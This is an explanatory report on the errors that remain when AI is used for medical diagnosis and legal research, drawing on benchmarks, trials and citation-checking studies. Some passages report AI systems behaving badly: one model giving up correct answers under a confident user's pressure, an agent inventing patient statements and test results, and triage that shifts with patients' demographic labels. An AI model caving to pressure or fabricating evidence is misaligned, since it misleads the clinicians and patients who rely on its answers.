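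Small tests can miss differences between models. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), five of seven models tied at 39 correct out of 40 on a test of clinical priorities. When the researchers added noise to the clinical information, the models' scores for extracting the relevant facts differed by a factor of 7.8. The models also differed in how consistent their judgments were when only the patient's demographic details changed.

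Very rare errors are even harder to test for. If a system makes no severe errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 severe errors in a million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose estimating how likely each test query is to trigger a bad behavior, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They studied behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry, so the method would need separate validation for clinical errors.

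### People make mistakes too

Because doctors miss fractures and lawyers misread cases, supporters of wider AI use argue that AI should be compared with the help people would otherwise get, rather than with perfection. In medicine, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They predict that AI alone will do better than both physicians and physician-AI teams at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis.

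They also argue that human oversight can make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cite a review of 106 experiments in which adding a person lowered performance on tasks where AI alone was better. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have a financial stake. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

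Rejecting a system for making any errors at all could leave patients with something worse, but a lower error rate than a professional's isn't enough to show that the system does less harm. Harm also depends on how many errors are caught. If a doctor is wrong 5% of the time and colleagues catch half of the errors, 2.5% of decisions end in an uncaught error. If an AI system is wrong 3% of the time but only a tenth of its errors are caught, the rate of uncaught errors is slightly higher, at 2.7%.

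Better performance on a task may also fail to improve patients' health. Ranji, a physician, makes this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, and cites a trial in Kenya. An earlier study of the same clinic network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For the trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the assistant and followed their patients for 14 days.

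Clinicians with the assistant recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the assistant prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial didn't establish a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Because the trial tested AI-assisted clinicians, it doesn't show whether AI alone would do better.

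To show that the remaining errors are acceptable, supporters need more trials like this one, run in ordinary practice and measuring outcomes that matter to patients. The trials would also need to be large enough to detect rare severe harm and to report results for unusual patients separately.

The argument is stronger when the alternative is no help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. Suppose 30 of 100 tenants facing eviction would miss a filing deadline without advice, and a chatbot's errors would cause only ten to miss it. The chatbot would be a large improvement, even with an error rate that no law firm would accept. But some of those tenants might otherwise have called a legal aid office that gives the right date, and the chatbot could leave them worse off. Supporters therefore need evidence on what users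 would otherwise do and how their cases end.

### Are AI errors worse than human ones?

Critics reply that an AI error can be worse than a human error of the same severity, partly because many users may get the same wrong answer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, even when the rule looks best to each decision-maker.

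Suppose 1,000 clinics each see a patient with the same unusual symptoms. If each doctor has an independent 5% chance of getting the diagnosis wrong, about 50 patients are misdiagnosed. If all the clinics rely on one model that has a 5% chance of misreading those symptoms, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 patients are misdiagnosed and a 95% chance that none are. The expected harm is the same, but the worst case is much worse, and a second opinion from another clinic is useless because it comes from the same model. However, one correction to the model could fix the problem at every clinic.

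Consulting more copies of a model adds little. If $N$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

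Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote on the radiology questions without retrieval. On average, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, and a doctor who saw them agree would probably be reassured.

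These findings don't show that AI errors are more correlated than human ones. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how we define independence and on which models and questions we compare. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people answering independently will choose it too, so the 33% baseline is probably too low. The type of error also matters. Naser found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, so agreement between models is useful for spotting invented references. Showing that AI errors are more correlated would require giving doctors or lawyers the same questions as the models and comparing how often members of each group make the same mistake.

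AI errors may also be harder to notice. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, where they often admit ignorance, whereas a language model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Without retrieval, confidence averaged 87.8% for high-risk errors and 94.9% for correct answers, which mostly supports the point about confidence.

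Schneier and Sanders also say that AI errors don't cluster around particular topics. The 15 dangerous radiology questions suggest that they can, but clustering helps reviewers only if they can recognize such questions in advance. The best evidence would come from mixing human and AI errors of equal severity and measuring how many of each reviewers catch.

The remaining objection concerns who is responsible for errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability rules assume a human is supervising. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that for now "physicians have to be in the loop". A supervisor gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but may still miss the error. In law, Williams argues that current rules leave the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it,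 including legal aid programs and people without lawyers. Critics could test the objection by comparing how often people harmed by AI errors and by professionals' errors obtain compensation.

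## What errors remain when AI is used for diagnosis?

When AI helps with diagnosis, the errors that remain after mitigation are mostly plausible, such as advice based on a false detail in the record, a symptom missing from a note, or a dosing schedule for a different disease. A careful prompt or an extra checking step can remove a large share of these errors, though some extra steps make the results worse. Doctors also miss many diagnoses, and Microsoft's system MAI-DxO has done far better than generalist physicians in simulated cases.

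### False details in the patient's record

Medical records contain mistakes, and a model can build on them. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting one made-up medical detail into otherwise standard cases. For example, a case might mention a blood test that doesn't exist, and the model might explain what the result means. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

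A single cautionary prompt cut the rate at which GPT-5 built on a false detail to 7.67%, which is still about one run in 13. If 200 of a hospital's 10,000 records (2%) each contained a false detail of this kind, GPT-5 would build on about 130 of those details without the prompt and 15 with it.

Ordinary mistakes may be harder to reject than planted ones. If a clerk copies a penicillin allergy from another patient's chart, the entry looks like any other allergy, and no prompt can supply the information that it is false. A deployer would also need to check that the prompt doesn't make the model doubt unusual but true details, such as a rare gene variant.

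The style of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues tested models with health misinformation from social media, 300 simulated cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which they had inserted a single false recommendation. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that models were especially likely to accept false claims in authoritative clinical prose, which is how most errors in a hospital record would appear. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

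Users can also introduce errors. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, abandoned a correct answer 46% of the time when a confident user insisted on a wrong one. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians had the most influence.

### Triage that changes with the patient's label

Omar and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, each in 33 versions. One version had no sociodemographic label, and each of the other 32 had a different one. GPT-5 answered the same four questions about every version: how urgent the case was, whether the patient needed further tests, what level of treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The medical content was the same in all versions of a case, so any systematic difference between them came from the label.

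For several historically marginalized groups, GPT-5 assigned higher urgency but recommended less advanced testing. It recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o did so in roughly 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o overall on this test and seemed worse on several measures.

These are errors of judgment rather than hallucinations, since GPT-5 can recommend too few tests without stating anything false. The cautionary prompt targeted made-up details, so there is little reason to expect it to help here. A deployer could remove irrelevant labels before sending a case to the model, but age, sex and some social circumstances affect diagnosis and have to stay.

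### Missing and invented sentences in clinical notes

Some doctors now use AI to turn a consultation into a written note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly by having GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock primary care consultations. Eighteen experiments with different prompts and workflows produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

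| | Sentences affected | Rate | Major errors | Share that were major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The notes averaged about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. These averages combine results from good and bad prompts, and one experiment started from a note that already contained errors, so they don't describe any particular product.

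Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact, for example by recording "no chest pain" after the patient had complained of it. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

The researchers then graded the risk from major errors by combining likelihood with consequence, an approach they adapted from medical device safety. The lowest of the five consequence levels covers a brief minor injury or inconvenience to one patient, and the highest covers death or permanent disability for several. Grading risk this way is more informative than counting errors, but the likelihood categories are coarse, with "medium" covering 10% to 60%.

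Some changes to the prompt and workflow greatly reduced the number of errors, while others greatly increased it. The table gives the total across 25 notes before and after three of these changes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More detailed rules on style and content | 4 → 1 (major only) | 24 → 10 |
| Better instructions for filling in a fixed set of fields | 4 → 3 (major and minor) | 61 → 0 |
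| Extracting separate facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 (major only) | 24 → 47 |

The more detailed rules required GPT-4 to include important negative findings such as "no fever", always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and preserve quantities. Extracting facts first made the notes much worse, perhaps because the extra step gave GPT-4 another chance to lose information, or because the isolated facts lost the context that made them clear.

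The fixed fields eliminated major omissions in the 25 notes tested, but the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts and measured the results on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Two of the three remaining hallucinations were major.

The researchers conclude that careful prompting can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. They compare their results with an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. With the more detailed rules, GPT-4 still left out 84 items across 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly fewer than in the earlier study, where a different team reviewed the notes. The researchers' own clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model when writing notes, but omitted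 less. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the baseline prompts.

Other tests have been less favorable. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older comparison, reviewers rated AI-written notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, compared with 4.50 for physicians' notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, with the result from Asgari and colleagues at the very bottom. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

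### Invented test results and unsuitable treatments

An AI agent that interviews a patient and orders tests can also invent the evidence for its diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* counted invented patient statements and test results in simulated consultations with OpenManus, a system of AI agents. The researchers used a second model, Llama 4, to filter them out.

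The original agent produced 728 fabrications on one set of cases. The filter blocked 73% of them, but the other 196 affected the diagnosis in 70% of cases. A version with medical adaptations and tools produced 461 fabrications. The filter blocked 80% of them, but the other 94 still affected the diagnosis in 36% of cases. Many diagnoses can be affected even when the filter blocks most fabrications, because the agent fabricates something in nearly every case. For test results, checking each number against the hospital's laboratory system would probably work better than asking another model.

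*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI treatment advice for acute stroke. Using several cooperating agents instead of a single model lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. These reductions are worthwhile, but the remaining rates are very high for an emergency, when doctors have little time to check the advice.

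Some wrong treatments look reasonable because they are correct for another disease. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically receive the drug every 3 to 12 weeks. Three of the four expert raters called the advice incorrect, but only one called it a hallucination, so a study that counted only hallucinations could miss most of the raters' objections. The researchers think a prompt restricting GPT-5 to cancer guidelines could have prevented the error, but they deliberately didn't use one.

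A list of possible diagnoses can also leave out the right one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the admission records of 158 real patients with rare blood diseases. The records were not public, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Each model listed ten possible diagnoses. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the correct disease in 70.3% of cases, so a doctor who considered only its suggestions would have missed the disease in the other 29.7%.

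All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases. These four had fewer publications than the diseases the models recognized more easily, apart from acquired hemophilia, and the patients' records contained fewer telltale keywords. This fits the earlier argument that models are weakest on facts that rarely appear in their training data. These models are now old, and newer ones may recognize more of the diseases.

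Yu and colleagues also ran each case five times and found that the more accurate models tended to give less consistent lists. A system that abstains whenever its answers vary could therefore withhold many useful suggestions made by a more accurate model.

### Patients who ask a chatbot directly

HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* describes a 60-year-old man who ended up in an emergency room after following medical guidance from a language model. He was extremely thirsty but refused water, and he believed his neighbor was trying to poison him. Hospital staff treated him for psychosis before laboratory tests pointed to bromism, or bromide poisoning.

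One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much harm can follow when no clinician sees the advice. Without a clinician, the catch rate in the formula for expected harm depends entirely on the patient. Patients can often correct a false statement about their own history, but few can recognize a dangerous recommendation. They can also accidentally include false details, for example by misremembering the name of a drug or test. Patients would have to write their own cautionary prompt, similar to the one Omar and colleagues used, unless the vendor had built one in.

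### MAI-DxO's results in simulated cases

The most impressive evidence for AI diagnosis comes from Microsoft's study in *Science*, which the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Physicians without references scored 22%, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

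MAI-DxO is an inference-time method because it organizes how an existing model works through a case. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, explains that one model plays five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

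In one of the study's examples, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's gastric bypass surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. Better use of existing information can fix this kind of error, but MAI-DxO was still wrong on about 52 of the 304 journal cases and one in five emergency cases.

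The setup is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the AI or physician starts with very little information and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to stop. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers and makes up a plausible result for any test that the original case doesn't mention.

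Making up results is a reasonable way to keep the simulation going, but made-up results are probably tidier than real ones, which can be late, ambiguous or wrong. The simulation also relies on a curated account of the patient, where GPT-5's tendency to build on false details would do little damage. A high score therefore doesn't contradict the results from Omar and colleagues.

The journal cases are also very different from ordinary practice. Generalists with references got 64% of them wrong, while about 5% of American adults in outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year, according to an estimate cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). In everyday practice, doctors also have to avoid diagnosing rare diseases in people who don't have them, and a set of cases that all have unusual diagnoses can't test this.

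If 10 in 10,000 patients have a rare disease, a system that recognizes it 83% of the time and wrongly suggests it for 2% of everyone else would find about eight of the ten and raise about 200 false alarms. MAI-DxO still led by 33 percentage points on the emergency cases, which are more relevant here.

박 reports that TechCrunch also objected to the comparison with generalists, on the grounds that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. The objection weakens the claim that AI is better than the best available care, but many patients can't see a specialist quickly, and for them a generalist may be the right comparison.

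As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation didn't show what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which could provide better evidence.

Doctors who use a highly accurate system also don't automatically become as accurate as it is. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Results from real patients are stronger for narrower AI systems that flag findings in images. In a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%.

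MAI-DxO's results therefore make a good case for using AI to suggest diagnoses a doctor may have missed, but they are much weaker evidence that it could safely replace the doctor. The potential benefit is large because diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, according to an estimate Sánchez cites.

### Which errors can someone notice at the bedside?

None of these studies measured how often staff notice each type of error during routine care, so the order below, from most to least visible, is a judgment based on what a person would have to do to find each one.

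| Type of error | What would expose it |
| --- | --- |
| A statement that plainly contradicts the patient's condition | Looking at the patient or asking a question |
| An invented test result | Opening the laboratory record |
| A treatment or dose meant for another disease | Knowing the relevant guideline, or looking it up |
| An invented or reversed statement in a note | Remembering the consultation, or checking the recording |
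| Advice based on a false detail in the record | Confirming the detail with the patient or the original source |
| An omission | Working out independently what the answer should contain |
| Advice that varies with the patient's label | Comparing many similar cases |

Advice based on a false detail in the record is hard to detect. A doctor who compares the advice with the record will find that they agree, which can make the advice seem correct. Omissions are even harder to detect because there is no suspicious sentence to look up.

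Biased triage is last because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Sánchez similarly distinguishes explicit contradictions, which clinicians can recognize at the bedside, from a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients, which went unnoticed in routine use of one hospital system.

Which errors are easiest to notice also depends on who is reading and when. The doctor who held the consultation may spot a reversed statement that afternoon, but a colleague who reads the note a month later probably won't. A patient using a chatbot alone might notice a reversed statement immediately but not know that the recommended dose is dangerous.

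## What errors remain when AI is used for legal research and advice?

AI research tools now mostly cite real law, but their answers often leave out something essential or rely on a case that doesn't support the point. In a demanding 2026 test, the best AI agent answered 43% of legal research questions completely and correctly. Lawyers working without AI also make many mistakes, and AI products outscored them in a 2025 comparison. The errors that reach court include false quotations attributed to real cases, which are harder to notice than invented cases.

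### Commercial research tools in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools that use RAG: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions with an outside body beforehand, so they couldn't choose them later to make the tools look good or bad. Some questions came from bar exam practice, others concerned points on which federal appeals courts disagree, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

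The graders judged correctness and groundedness separately. An answer is correct if it states the law accurately and addresses the question. It is grounded if the authorities it cites support its claims. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* for that right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

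An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares, excluding incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, among complete answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
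| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left most questions without a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of cases and statutes, so it often found no relevant material. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers had more chances to include a mistake, and one mistake was enough to count against the tool.

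The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw's tool, which often found useful documents but misinterpreted them. One of its answers claimed that a court had recognized players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement.

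Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule. The mistake would be hard to catch by clicking on the link because *Lopez* is a real and relevant case. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left the statements in place, which would hide the source of the claims most likely to be false.

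The vendors defined hallucination more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests and said that it promised linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection". Few of the errors described above would count as hallucinations under either standard, because the cited documents exist.

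The companies also controlled who could test their products. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the first results, which covered its Practical Law product, had come out. A fairer objection is that Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They say their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use.

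The tests are more than two years old, and Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. The percentages also leave out an important kind of error, because accurate answers counted as correct even if they didn't fully address the question.

### Nearly right answers in 2026

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, counts an incomplete answer as a failure. Fifteen practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions about US law, each with a list of items a correct answer must contain (nine on average). To pass, an answer must contain every item, and every source it links to must be valid.

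The researchers tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Each worked as an agent that could search and read the web and a free database of court opinions, with up to three hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. GPT-5.5 reached 40.0%, and the weakest model reached 12.6%.

Claude Opus 4.8 also earned 85.4% of the available partial credit, so most of the answers that failed were still largely correct. If it had met each of nine requirements independently 85.4% of the time, only about 24% of its answers would have passed ($0.854^9$). The actual pass rate is much higher, so the misses cluster in particular questions. A lawyer who knew which questions those were could rely on the agent more safely.

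Across all 13 models, 44.2% of answers passed on health law but only 14.9% on family law, where the best model reached 24.4%. The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 29.9% on the rest.

The next table divides the answers from all 13 models by outcome. The figure for less important requirements is what remains after subtracting the others.

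| Outcome | Share of answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Fully correct | 27 |
| Missed at least one of the most important requirements | 30 |
| Missed only less important requirements | 39 |
| Met every requirement but failed the source check | 4 |

The most important requirements include the central legal conclusion, so missing one can make the whole answer useless. Even the less important ones often call for a particular statute or controlling case. By contrast, few answers failed only because of a bad link. Omissions therefore make up a large part of the remaining errors, as they did in AI-written medical notes. The benchmark doesn't report how many answers contained a false statement, so its failure rates can't be compared with the 17% to 33% from 2024.

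Retrieval greatly improved the answers. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.7% of questions fully correct and earned 63.0% of the partial credit. Training apparently gave it a good deal of legal knowledge, but rarely enough for a complete answer. Retrieval helps much more here than with X-rays because the missing information is usually text that a search can find.

More searching alone did not ensure correct answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% of questions fully correct, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. The stronger agents put more of their effort into reading and verifying authorities and less into repeated searches.

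GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which adds some error. In a trial on 45 answers, its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority of three lawyers 86.7% of the time. The lawyers' own agreement rate was 87.9%, so experts sometimes disagree about whether an answer is complete. Newer models have since come out and may well do better.

The benchmark covers research more than advice. It includes only questions with objective answers, so it leaves out matters such as whether to settle a case, how to negotiate, or how much risk a client should accept. An agent that scored 100% could still give poor advice on any of these.

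### Why AI products can score 80% and beat lawyers

An earlier comparison from the same company looks much more favorable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Human graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

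The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The three legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but they averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

The difference between 80% here and 42.9% on Legal Research Bench doesn't mean that AI got worse. The questions and models were different, and so was the scoring. Graders in the 2025 study gave each answer up to three points for accuracy:

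- 3 points for a correct answer with, at most, minor omissions
- 2 points for a correct conclusion with some small errors or gaps
- 1 point for a correct answer with problems serious enough to cast doubt on the whole
- 0 points for a wrong answer or no answer

If four of ten answers earn the full three points and the other six earn two, the accuracy score is 80%. A strict pass-or-fail test might pass only the first four. Eight perfect answers and two completely wrong ones would also score 80% but would pose a very different risk to a client.

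The lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points largely because they wrote short, direct answers that left out parts of the reference answer. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits because they barely discussed the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%.

Another question was about a buyer's rights when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. A lawyer who asked the question would probably notice the mistake, but a client might not.

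Some of the study's reported margins are inconsistent with its total scores. The study reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won the rest by an average of nine. Those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the total scores imply a lead of five to nine. The claim that AI "can far exceed lawyer capability" where it is strongest rests partly on the 31-point margin, so it warrants some caution.

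The choice of products may also have inflated AI's results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Still, the study is good evidence that matching lawyers is much easier than answering perfectly. Nobody has reported how lawyers would do under the stricter rules of the 2026 benchmark, and they might fail many of the questions too.

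### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues tested how often ChatGPT fabricates citations when it drafts legal documents instead of answering research questions. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

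The increase is statistically significant, but it is one step back after a very large improvement, and the experiment includes nothing newer than GPT-5.1. The rates also cover only the most obvious errors, where no such case exists or the name and the reference belong to different cases. Liu and colleagues identify five kinds of error in real filings:

| Error | What is wrong | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
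| Non-existent citation | The reference leads to no case | Look up the reference |
| Mismatched case name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare the names |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the claim | Open the cited page |
| False quotation | The quoted words aren't in the case | Search the text of the opinion |
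| Misrepresented content | The case doesn't support the claim | Read and understand the opinion |

Correcting all five errors would still not make a citation safe to use. A brief could quote an overruled case accurately, with the right name and page, and the argument would still fail. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists other errors of this sort, such as treating a dissent as binding or applying a rule at the wrong stage of a case. The free case-law database that Liu and colleagues used does not show whether a decision is still good law.

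### What an automated checker catches

Another AI system might be able to find these errors in drafting tools' output. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts and tested AI checkers on 390 of them. The full set included 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written errors were unlikely, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts were case descriptions written by language models. The checkers could look up cases, search the web and read opinions before deciding what was wrong.

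GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a measure called recall. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.408 \times 0.844}{0.408 + 0.844} = 0.55$$

F1 doesn't directly say how much work the checker creates, but precision and recall do:

$$\text{false alarms} = \text{errors caught} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

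The table applies this to a set of documents with 100 citation errors.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 63 | 37 | 20 |

With search, GPT-5 raises about three false alarms for every two errors it catches. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than twice as many errors. A court screening thousands of filings might prefer Claude's short list of mostly genuine problems. A lawyer about to file an important brief might accept the extra work of checking GPT-5's false alarms, but would still need to read the cases because GPT-5 misses 16 in 100 errors.

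About a quarter of the citations in the full set contained errors, so the balance could be worse in a typical brief, where errors may be rarer. GPT-5 raised roughly 0.4 false alarms for every correct citation, assuming that the tested part had the same share of errors as the full set. At that rate, it would raise about eight false alarms in a brief with 19 correct citations and one bad one, compared with about one for Claude Opus 4.8.

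Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the available data. In the test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the 132 correct citations that the free database didn't return, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, flagged 65.9%. The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers made in the original briefs, so an unexpected warning can be useful.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of false quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented content, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, largely because many official page numbers are available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis. The quotation result suggests that GPT-5, at least, handles these errors well when it can get the text, although Liu and colleagues list them among the errors that models struggle with most.

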